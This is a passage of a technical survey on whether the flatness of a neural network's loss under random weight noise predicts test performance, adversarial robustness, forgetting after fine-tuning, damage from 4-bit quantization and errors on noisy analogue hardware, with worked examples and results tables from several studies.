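Stutz and colleagues found a clearer relation in adversarial training, which trains a classifier on images altered slightly to fool it. Such networks tend to overfit, meaning that their loss on altered training images keeps falling while their loss on altered test images starts to rise. In this case, the rise began soon after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training, the loss on altered test images was around 4, worse than the 2.30 of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability.

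For each test image, Stutz and colleagues perturbed the weights at random and found the alteration of the image that most increased the perturbed network's loss. From that loss they subtracted the corresponding loss for the unperturbed network. They limited each layer's perturbation to a fraction, up to a half, of the length of that layer's weight vector. Their measure is similar to the gap, but the noise is scaled to each layer's weights and confined to a ball instead of being Gaussian, and the loss includes the attack on the image.

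Flatter networks had lower loss on altered test images. This held across many training methods and also during training, when flatness declined as overfitting set in. The relation was stronger when flatness was measured with random weight perturbations than with worst-case ones. Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite for ordinary classifiers.

Two features of the design weaken the result as evidence that flatness *predicts* performance. Stutz and colleagues measured flatness on test examples, so the measure and the outcome share data. Also, a network that is confidently wrong has a high loss, which small changes in its scores can shift a lot, so confidence could raise both the measure and the loss. The result also concerns the loss under attack, and Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to go with robustness to altered images.

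### Transformers and fine-tuned models

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* tested whether the relation holds in larger and more varied models. It scaled each perturbation to the size of the weight, which removes the rescaling objection. It tested a strong hypothesis, that flatness and test performance are closely correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest models do well even if some sharp ones do too. Neither hypothesis held in any of its main comparisons.

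- **ImageNet from scratch.** The comparison covered 56 vision transformers, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Depending on the version of the measure, sharpness was either uninformative or higher for the *better* models.
- **Fine-tuned CLIP.** CLIP is a network pretrained on images and their captions. Among 72 versions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not identify the ones with the lowest test error. On drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs, the sharper versions did better.
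- **Fine-tuned BERT.** BERT is a language model from 2018. The 50 versions here had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and differed only in their random seeds. They did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error on one set of trick sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. The correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

The paper's main results use worst-case sharpness. The paper reports that average-case versions, which are more similar to the gap, also did not consistently track test performance.

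The learning rate probably explains much of this pattern. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter models, as the stability limit for gradient descent suggests. When training starts from random weights, a higher learning rate often improves performance on new data too, so flatness and performance rise together. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can destroy useful features learned in pretraining, which hurts performance most on unusual images. Performance then falls even as flatness rises. The gap may therefore reflect the learning rate, whose effect on performance depends on whether training starts from random or pretrained weights.

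The images in the CLIP comparison also came from different distributions than the training data. The PAC-Bayes bound assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it does not apply to those images.

### Data augmentation and confidence

To check whether the failure came from using transformers or large datasets, *A Modern Look* returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 vision transformers and 200 classifiers with 18 layers. It kept only models with at most 1% training error. Among the 18-layer classifiers, flatter models did better within each group trained with the same settings for data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and mixup (training on blends of two images). With all groups combined, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another.

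A small invented example shows how this can happen.

| Model | Augmentation | Gap | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.10 | 8% |
| B | no | 0.20 | 10% |
| C | yes | 0.30 | 4% |
| D | yes | 0.40 | 6% |

Within each group, the flatter model has the lower error. But every model without augmentation is flatter than every model with it and has a higher error. Flatness therefore ranks two of the six pairs correctly and four incorrectly, which gives τ = −0.33.

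Jiang and colleagues had deliberately left augmentation out of their study. Augmented models often could not reach the required training loss, and they nearly always did better on new images, so any measure that merely detected augmentation would have looked predictive. Excluding it was reasonable for a controlled experiment, but it means their positive result doesn't cover one of the most common ways of improving an image classifier.

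Part of the difference in flatness between such groups may come from confidence. For a two-class classifier that assigns probability p to the wrong answer, the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the classifier's score is p(1 − p). This is about 0.010 at a loss of 0.01 and 0.086 at a loss of 0.10. Other things being equal, the model with the lower training loss will look almost nine times as flat, even if both make the same predictions. Scaling up the outputs of a classifier with no training errors can therefore lower both its loss and its gap without changing how it classifies any new image.

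*A Modern Look* corrects for this in some of its measures by dividing the outputs by their standard deviation across classes. The correction changes the correlations considerably, but the corrected measures still don't work across groups of models. For the small vision transformers, the uncorrected version had a correlation of −0.68 with test error, so sharper models tended to have lower error.

### Flatness for which function?

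*A Modern Look* also includes a case where the right measure can be worked out by hand. The model predicts a number from inputs x₁ to x_d using coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, each the product of two weights. There are more coefficients than examples, so many solutions fit the training data perfectly.

With equal noise on all the weights, the gap for small σ is proportional to the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ², so doubling every uᵢ and halving every vᵢ changes the gap. If the noise variance is instead proportional to |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| for uᵢ and to |vᵢ|/|uᵢ| for vᵢ, this rescaling has no effect. The gap is then proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, while the corresponding worst-case measure depends only on the largest coefficient.

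Suppose two solutions have coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The absolute values add up to 1 and 2, so the first solution is better by the gap. The largest coefficients are 1 and 0.5, so the second is better by the worst-case measure. The gap is the better guide to performance on new data if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is the better guide if all the inputs matter about equally.

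In a simulation with 200 coefficients, 90% of them truly zero, the scaled average-case measure had a τ of about 0.8 with the test loss. That is far better than any flatness measure in the large study by Jiang and colleagues, but it required knowing beforehand that most of the coefficients were zero. No measure of flatness can be right for every dataset, because flatness depends on the function a model has learned, and whether that function is good depends on the data.

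Sometimes the correct function is the sharper one. In the network with two weights, for example, learning a feature of strength 3 instead of 1 triples the gap under equal noise. Comparing flatness therefore makes sense only between models that fit the data equally well.

Longer pretraining made Springer and colleagues' small language models better on held-out text but also more fragile, so the same conflict occurs in practice.

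Newer work has not settled the question. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile. But Cheng and colleagues' predictions, described earlier, mostly succeeded when they combined the gap at large noise with the size of the weights. This fits the PAC-Bayes bound, which uses the gap only in combination with a measure of the weights' size.

### Changing the gap on purpose

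All these studies compare models that differ in many ways. A more direct test is to change the gap and see whether performance on new data changes with it.

Rescaling the layers is the cleanest such intervention, and it changes the gap under equal noise without affecting performance on new data. Dziugaite and colleagues make a similar point about support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier. A standard bound for them depends on the length of the weight vector. Multiplying the weights by 10 after training makes that bound much worse without changing any predictions. The length is informative only because of how training produced it. Raw flatness can likewise be a useful sign of good training without causing good performance.

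To learn whether lowering the gap in a way that does change the predictions helps, researchers have trained directly on the averaged loss.

The use of random weight noise to regularize training is older than modern deep learning. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 1996 paper by An that proposed it. It also describes Möllenhoff and Khan's (2023) result that SAM's worst-case objective is an optimal relaxation of the averaged loss.

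Bisla and colleagues report that their version, LPF-SGD, performed better on new data than the common training methods they compared it with. They also prove that it converges to a point with a smaller generalization error than ordinary stochastic gradient descent does. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, using one noisy gradient per step helped only slightly, and using antithetic pairs helped more.

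The gains are modest partly because noise large enough to smooth the loss landscape also disrupts training. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2024) derives a bound on the training loss that contains an extra term proportional to β³σ²d, where β is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. With a million parameters (d), doubling σ from 0.01 to 0.02 raises σ²d from 100 to 400, which quadruples the extra term and slows convergence.

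The paper's remedy is to bring the ordinary loss back into the objective. If the averaged loss has weight λ and the ordinary loss 1 − λ, the objective is

λL_σ(θ) + (1 − λ)L(θ) = L(θ) + λG_σ(θ).

The mixture is the ordinary loss plus a reduced penalty on the gap, so training can use a larger σ and account for a wider region without the noise dominating every step. The paper also uses gradients from earlier steps to shape the noise.

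If training to shrink the gap improves test accuracy, that does not prove the smaller gap caused the improvement. Noise also changes the training path, the effective step size and the size of the weights, any of which can affect performance by itself. Jiang and colleagues point out that a failure to improve would also be hard to interpret, because the penalty might make optimization harder or ordinary training might already be reducing the same quantity.

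Zhang and colleagues' comparison of pairs with two independent draws is better controlled, because both methods use the same amount of computation. Pairs did better, but they also make the gradient estimates less noisy, so the methods differ in more than flatness. Still, the interventions improve performance on new data often enough that training on the averaged loss is worth trying when overfitting is a problem and there is enough computing power for it.

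### When to rely on it

A smaller gap is most likely to indicate better performance on new data when the models share an architecture, a dataset and an augmentation policy, start from random weights, reach the same low training loss, and differ mainly in learning rate, batch size or weight decay. The noise should also be scaled to the weights, or the networks should have weights of comparable scale. Outside those conditions, a smaller gap may go with either better or worse performance. None of the large correlation studies above tested language models that generate text, so they give little reason to choose between such models by their gaps.

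Where held-out data exist, they provide a simpler way to estimate performance on new data. If a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 held-out images wrong, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 6.2%, provided nobody used those images to choose the model. This requires only one evaluation of the unperturbed model. The PAC-Bayes bound in the earlier example adds at least 9 percentage points at σ = 0.5 before counting the gap itself, and it applies only to the noisy copies of the model.

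## Does the gap predict damage from fine-tuning, quantization and faulty hardware?

A model's performance on held-out data doesn't show how well it will perform after someone changes its weights. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model before releasing it, and they often store its weights in fewer bits. Both changes can cause forgetting, which is a rise in the model's pretraining loss or a drop in its earlier benchmark scores. Gaussian noise is an easy substitute for such changes because testers don't need to know what the changes will be.

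To see when the substitute should work, write Δ for the change in the weights. If the slope at the trained weights is negligible, the loss rises by about

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½‖Δ‖² κ(Δ), where κ(Δ) = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖².

Here κ is the curvature along the direction of the change. For Gaussian noise, κ is typically the average curvature, Tr H/d, but for a fine-tuning update it can be very different. In the model with 10,010 parameters, the average curvature is 0.2, and about 0.1% of the noise's squared length lies in the ten steep directions. A fine-tuning update with 1% of its squared length in those directions has a κ of about 1.1 and does 5.5 times as much damage as noise of the same length. An update of that length with no component in those directions does half as much damage as the noise.

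The gap can still rank models correctly if fine-tuning moves the weights about equally far along the steep directions in all of them. That condition has to be tested experimentally.

### Longer pretraining

Springer and colleagues added noise to the weights of models with 15 to 90 million parameters and found that longer pretraining made the models more fragile. As the training budget grew, perplexity after noise first fell and then rose. With larger noise, the rise began at a smaller budget.

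Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on mathematics problems, code, question answering and text classification, and measured perplexity on the original kind of web text. With a fixed learning rate, the pattern was the same as under noise. The rise in perplexity grew steadily with pretraining. At high learning rates, the final perplexity first fell and then rose as pretraining continued, and the turning point came earlier as the learning rate increased. They call the pattern common to both experiments "progressive sensitivity". A fixed learning rate is only roughly comparable to a fixed noise scale, and they do not formally justify the comparison, but the two experiments agree closely.

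Choosing the learning rate that works best for the new task, as people do in practice, weakened the effect but didn't remove it. With more pretraining, web-text perplexity eventually got worse for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and perplexity on the new task got worse for two. A more sensitive model can avoid extra damage if its best update is smaller. If the curvature doubles but the best update becomes 30% shorter, the update's squared length roughly halves and the damage stays about the same. Noise of a fixed size can't reflect this change in update length.

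A second difference is that the damage from fine-tuning depends on how much the new task conflicts with pretraining, which Gaussian noise cannot measure. The linear network from the earlier noise analysis shows this. Suppose pretraining teaches the network a feature of strength s, and the new task needs the same feature at strength t. Learning the feature in pretraining lowers the pretraining loss by s², and fine-tuning then raises it by (t − s)². The fine-tuned network therefore ends up with a higher pretraining loss than if it had never learned the feature in pretraining only if t is more than twice s. With s = 1 and t = 1.2, fine-tuning adds only 0.04 to the loss. Under noise with σ = 0.1 in 100 × 100 matrices, the same feature adds about 2 to the gap, whatever the new task is.

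The effect also appears in OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, whose developers published checkpoints from different stages of training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these checkpoints on a dataset of human preferences to make them follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion, although the base model had kept improving throughout training.

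This reversal did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because the larger model had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the 1B model. It would need about 21 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. The 1B comparison also doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of a lower learning rate, because its checkpoints come from a single run with a falling learning rate. The small models avoid this problem because each had its own learning-rate schedule that ended at zero.

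Progressive sensitivity does not hold from the very start of training, although Springer and colleagues conjecture that it is universal. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) plotted the loss of models with 93 and 170 million parameters along a random direction. The valley around the weights widened early in training. Later, smaller batches gave wider valleys. They attribute the effect of batch size to randomness in the gradients, which pushes the weights towards wide valleys and grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size.

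The two results are compatible, because even the shortest run of the 30-million-parameter model covered about 130 tokens per parameter, which is probably well past the early phase. The learning-rate schedules also differed, since Zhou and colleagues kept the rate constant after warm-up and Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero. If the gradient-noise explanation is right, how training ends should matter as well as how long it lasts.

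### Making a model more robust in advance

Watts and colleagues tested this by changing how they pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters. They tried SAM, higher peak learning rates, and a shorter annealing period (the final stretch of training, when the learning rate falls). All three made the models more robust to noise, 4-bit storage and fine-tuning.

The largest reduction in forgetting, 80%, came from a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. At the same loss on the new task, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 in the standard model and 0.1 in the one trained with SAM. The task loss has to be equal because a model could otherwise avoid forgetting by learning nothing. SAM's advantage was smallest on an instruction dataset, probably because its text resembled the pretraining data.

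Watts and colleagues found that models trained with SAM forgot less even when compared with models of equal pretraining loss. They made this comparison to rule out the possibility that SAM merely trains more slowly and so stops before the model becomes fragile.

The most robust models came from different settings than those that gave the lowest pretraining loss. For the 60-million-parameter model, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but damage from 4-bit storage kept falling and fine-tuning results kept improving as the rate rose to 0.003, the highest value tried. An annealing period of 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning on code.

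These interventions are stronger evidence that the gap predicts damage from fine-tuning than the effect of longer pretraining is. If damage from noise and damage from fine-tuning had grown together only because both increase over training, we would not expect three different changes to the training method to reduce both. But the interventions show only that a smaller gap goes with less forgetting, not that a gap half as large means half as much forgetting.

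Using SAM only during the last 10% of training kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation, whereas using it throughout doubles the computation. Watts and colleagues therefore took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion, once with the standard optimizer AdamW and once with SAM. Before any further changes, the AdamW version averaged 43.2 on ten benchmarks and the SAM version 42.9.

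The SAM version lost 31% less benchmark performance after fine-tuning on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA (both mathematics datasets) and 35% less on Tülu-3, a dataset of instructions. The paper is inconsistent about the fourth dataset, MusicPile, which consists of text about music. According to the results section, the SAM version is more robust "across all four datasets", but according to the conclusion, SAM did not reduce forgetting on MusicPile. The conclusion is probably right, because it names MusicPile as an exception and raises the question of why it differs, while the results section gives percentages only for the other three. It is safer to count SAM as reducing forgetting on three of the four datasets.

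The tests with Gaussian noise cover only the models with 20 to 150 million parameters. The 1B results therefore show that SAM also benefits a larger model, but they don't show that the gap would have predicted those benefits.

### Rounding weights to four bits

Quantization stores each weight as one of a few allowed values. Suppose a layer's weights have a typical size of 0.05 and range from −0.15 to 0.15. Four bits allow 16 values, which are 0.02 apart if evenly spaced. Rounding then moves each weight by at most 0.01, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.02/√12, or 0.006.

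The damage from small errors depends only on their covariance, so uncorrelated rounding errors should do about as much damage as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.006, which is 12% of the typical weight. With eight bits, the rounded values are 17 times closer together, so the damage would be almost 300 times smaller for a quadratic loss.

Isotropic noise should approximate quantization better than it approximates other practical changes to the weights, and the results for small models fit this. In the 60-million-parameter models, the damage from 4-bit rounding grew with longer training, as did the damage from noise. At 24 billion training tokens, rounding raised the loss by 0.14 without SAM and by 0.08 with it. At the largest training budgets, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM.

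The noise in those experiments was 0.9% to 2.5% of the length of each layer's weight vector, so it was probably several times smaller than the 4-bit rounding errors. The agreement in ranking is encouraging, but noise as large as the rounding errors would be better for predicting the actual rise in loss.

The gap predicts an average, whereas quantizing a model by a fixed rule produces one particular set of errors. In the 10,010-parameter model, the result of a single noise draw typically differs from the mean by 22%. Measuring the gap could reveal that quantization will damage one model three times as much as another, but a predicted difference of 10% would mean little. Since quantizing a model takes little computation, a developer who has already chosen a format can test the quantized model directly. The gap is more useful during pretraining, before anyone has chosen a format.

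The 1B result needs a closer look. Four-bit storage lowered the average benchmark score to 38.9 for the AdamW version and 40.6 for the SAM version. Watts and colleagues measured both drops from 43.2, which gives 4.3 and 2.6 points, or 40% less damage with SAM. Most of the difference comes from a single benchmark, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K:

| Benchmarks | AdamW, before | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, before | SAM, 4-bit |
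|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Mean of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

On the other nine benchmarks, the same calculation shows that SAM reduced the drop from 2.3 to 1.9 points, or by only 17%, so the 40% average reduction does not imply a similar reduction on most tasks. The large gain on GSM8K may still be real. A mathematics problem takes many steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the answer, so such problems may reveal damage that multiple-choice questions miss.

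### When the quadratic formula overestimates the damage

Watts and colleagues also tested the approximation ½ΔᵀHΔ on small models fine-tuned on code. They used the actual weight change Δ from each fine-tuning run and compared the predicted pretraining loss with the measured loss. The prediction was usually too high. It was close after short pretraining or with a low fine-tuning learning rate, and became less accurate with longer pretraining or a higher learning rate. It was also more accurate for models trained with SAM.

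This is compatible with the earlier examples, such as x²/2 + x⁴, in which the formula underestimates the damage from Gaussian noise, because both errors can occur in the same model. The earlier network with two weights, whose loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², is an example at the minimum (1, 1).

Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights to (2, 0.5), so that Δ = (1, −0.5). The product is still 1, so the loss does not rise, but the quadratic formula predicts a rise of ½(1 − 0.5)² = 0.125. The formula overestimates the damage because the weights moved along a curved valley of minima, and the Hessian describes only the valley's direction at the starting point.

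Gaussian noise does not follow the valley. Its typical length matches that of the update when σ ≈ 0.79. At this σ, the trace formula predicts a gap of 0.63, but the true gap is 0.82 because noise in each weight amplifies the effect of noise in the other.

Even a single direction can show both errors. Moving t times as far along the same straight line, to (1 + t, 1 − t/2), raises the loss by

0.125t²(1 − t)².

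The quadratic prediction is 0.125t², which is too high for t below 2 and too low for t above 2. Watts and colleagues looked only at the points where training ended and did not test whether curved valleys explain the overestimates.

The omitted slope could also contribute. If fine-tuning moves the weights slightly downhill on the pretraining loss, a formula without the slope will predict too much damage.

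In the 60-million-parameter models, flatter training also reduced κ, the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes. This is the more important test for the gap. κ grew with the amount of pretraining, but more slowly with SAM than with AdamW, and it fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose. So SAM and higher peak learning rates flatten the loss in the direction of fine-tuning on code, as well as on average. The comparison is imperfect because each pretrained model has its own fine-tuning direction, so κ depends on both the model and the fine-tuning run.

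### Muon and AdamW

The model with the smaller gap can also be the one that suffers more damage, as in the comparison of optimizers by Li and colleagues. AdamW scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Muon makes the update to each weight matrix equally large along all of the update's singular directions. In the noise tests described earlier, models trained with AdamW always had the smaller gap, and their advantage grew with the training budget. In the median case, the noise needed to raise the loss by a given amount was about 1.4 times as large for AdamW as for Muon.

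The gap alone does not decide how well a model survives fine-tuning. If it did, AdamW would always do best. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with 30 to 600 million parameters on four datasets, in about 29,000 runs, and compared the best combinations of task loss and pretraining loss that each optimizer achieved. For a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on StackMathQA, Muon was better when pretraining used 2.4 billion tokens, and AdamW was better at larger budgets. The other datasets and model sizes also showed a reversal.

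What the gap leaves out is that Muon starts from a lower pretraining loss. Write L_M and G_M for Muon's loss and gap, and L_A and G_A for AdamW's. After noise, AdamW has the lower loss only if

G_M − G_A > L_A − L_M.

Suppose Muon's loss before noise is 0.10 lower than AdamW's and its gap is 0.04 larger. Muon is then still ahead by 0.06 after noise. With more training, its lead before noise might shrink to 0.03 while the difference between the gaps grows to 0.08. AdamW would then be ahead by 0.05 after noise, although Muon has the larger gap in both cases.

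Li and colleagues found this. The next table gives the smallest pretraining budget, in tokens per parameter, at which AdamW overtakes Muon. δ is the size of the noise as a fraction of each weight matrix's length.

| Parameters | After noise, δ = 0.05 | After noise, δ = 0.1 | After noise, δ = 0.2 | After fine-tuning, range over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 160 | 40 | 20 | 80 to 640 |
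| 60M | 80 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 100M | 160 | 40 | 10 | 40 to 80 |
| 300M | 80 | 40 | 10 | 10 to 40 |
| 600M | above 20 | 20 | 5 or less | 5 to 20 |

The averaged loss, L + G, thus shows a crossover that the gap alone does not. With δ = 0.1 or more, it also correctly shows that the crossover does not move to larger budgets as models grow. At δ = 0.1, however, it understates how much the crossover falls. Between 30 and 600 million parameters, the crossover after fine-tuning falls by a factor of 8 to 64, depending on the dataset, while the crossover after noise falls by a factor of only 2 at δ = 0.1 and at least 4 at δ = 0.2.

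No single noise level δ gives the right crossover for every model and dataset. At 60 million parameters, δ = 0.05 matches the fine-tuning result exactly, but δ = 0.2 puts the switch to AdamW at a quarter of the correct budget. Researchers can find a δ that agrees with the fine-tuning results once they have them, but they don't know which δ to use to predict those results.

The crossover also depends on the fine-tuning method. Li and colleagues repeated the test with two ways of reducing forgetting, mixing pretraining text into the new data and penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for the pretraining loss. On some datasets, these methods moved the 60-million-parameter model's crossover from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. AdamW was still ahead at large budgets, except for one reversal at the largest. Measuring loss under noise in the pretrained model cannot predict this fourfold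 shift, because the shift depends on a fine-tuning method chosen later.

### Losing half the facts

Li and colleagues studied the reversal in a toy model, a linear associative memory in which one d × d matrix W stores N facts. Each fact pairs a random key vector uᵢ with a random value vector vᵢ. To look up fact i, the memory computes the score vⱼᵀWuᵢ for every stored value vⱼ and returns the value with the highest score.

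They trained one copy of the memory with Muon and another with plain gradient descent, then perturbed each trained matrix to

W′ = W + σ‖W‖ξ,

where ξ is a random matrix of length 1. Here σ is the length of the noise relative to the length of the whole matrix, not the standard deviation of the noise in each weight. They recorded σ₅₀, the value of σ at which the memory loses half of the facts it could recover without noise. A higher σ₅₀ means a more robust memory. It is an inverted version of the gap, with lost facts instead of a rise in loss, and it avoids noise levels at which both memories lose almost nothing or almost everything.

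The comparison excludes memories so full that, even without noise, they can't recover nearly all their facts, since the two methods would then have retained different facts. Among the rest, Muon had the higher σ₅₀ when there were few facts per dimension, and gradient descent did when there were many. The order changed at about 1.3 facts per dimension with d = 256 and at about 11 with d = 512. With d = 64, gradient descent had the higher σ₅₀ even at the smallest number tested.

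This resembles the reversal in language models but differs in three ways. First, Muon is compared with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. Second, the optimizers change order in robustness to noise itself, while in language models AdamW has the smaller gap throughout and only the order of the sum L + G changes. Third, the crossover moves to more facts per dimension as the memory grows, but to fewer tokens per parameter as language models grow. The experiment shows that an optimizer's robustness can depend on the amount of data, but it does not explain why Muon does better after fine-tuning at small budgets.

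Li and colleagues link the two settings with a quantity they call the margin-to-spread ratio. For one prediction, it is the difference between the correct answer's score and the mean score of the wrong answers, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. In the memory, zero-mean weight noise adds variance but leaves the average margin unchanged, so a wrong answer is less likely to outscore a correct one that has a high ratio.

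Across 72 pretrained language models, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the noise level needed to raise the loss by 0.05. Measuring it takes less compute than measuring the gap, because it requires no noisy copies of the model. But at small budgets the ratio is higher for Muon, even though Muon is less robust to noise there. So the ratio can rank most models correctly and still misrank the two optimizers that Li and colleagues set out to compare.

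### Noisy hardware

Some chips for neural networks store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device. Such analogue chips could use less energy than digital ones, but circuit noise, manufacturing differences and gradual drift change the stored weights. For these chips, weight noise models the actual damage, and the aim is to keep accuracy high when the weights are disturbed.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* trains image classifiers to run on analogue chips by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at each training step. The noise is scaled to the largest weight in each filter, because a chip has to fit the weights into a limited range of conductances. The experiments suggest that the noise in training should be larger than the noise expected in use, whereas earlier work, according to the paper, assumed that the two should match. The table shows test accuracy in per cent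 for an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Noise in training | No noise in use | 0.02 in use | 0.03 in use | 0.05 in use | 0.07 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| 0.03 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 75.8 | 68.0 | 52.6 |
| 0.05 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| 0.07 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 75.2 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| 0.08 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

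Under noise of 0.05, training with the same level of noise raises accuracy by 14 points and lowers accuracy on a perfect chip by less than one point. Training with more noise than the network will face in use adds a smaller gain. Under noise of 0.07, raising the training noise from 0.07 to 0.08 adds 2 points, and at the lowest noise level the advantage is too small to matter. Each figure averages only three trained networks with ten noise draws each, so the large benefit of training with noise is much more certain than the best amount of noise to use.

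The paper explains this with a PAC-Bayes bound. More training noise shrinks the bound's complexity term, so the bound can be lowest when training uses more noise than the chip will produce.

In a second experiment, on the Tiny-ImageNet photographs, the network trained with noise of 0.08 had the worst loss on noisy training data at every noise level tested, but the best accuracy on noisy test data. Choosing a network by its average training loss under noise would have ruled out the most accurate one. For hardware, engineers should therefore measure both the loss and the gap on held-out examples.

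SAM did better than training with random noise when the noise during use was small, but not when it was large. Large steps up the gradient moved the weights to points where the new gradient was close to zero, so training stalled. Random noise caused the same problem to a lesser degree. Gradually increasing the size of the disturbance during training helped both methods. The paper reports that simulations of analogue hardware support its results.

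The paper justifies using Gaussian noise on the grounds that a constant shift in the weights can be corrected, and that the sum of many errors in a layer is close to Gaussian even when the individual errors are not. This is reasonable for independent errors. If the devices tend to drift together, the sum may still be Gaussian, but its size will be very different. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs of size 1, and each weight has an error with standard deviation 0.01. Independent errors change the unit's total input by about 0.32. With a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors, the change is about 3.2, ten times as large. Correcting the average shift would not help if the shift varied unpredictably from chip to chip or over time.

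Digital faults are even less like Gaussian noise. In the bfloat16 format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.05 into about 10³⁷. One such fault can ruin a model that is very robust to small errors in every weight, so a gap measured at ordinary noise scales does not predict this damage.

The sampling procedure does not require Gaussian noise. An engineer who has recorded a chip's errors can add those to the weights instead, with their correlations intact, and average the rise in loss in the same way. The result is a better estimate of the damage on that chip, though it is no longer the gap G_σ as defined here.
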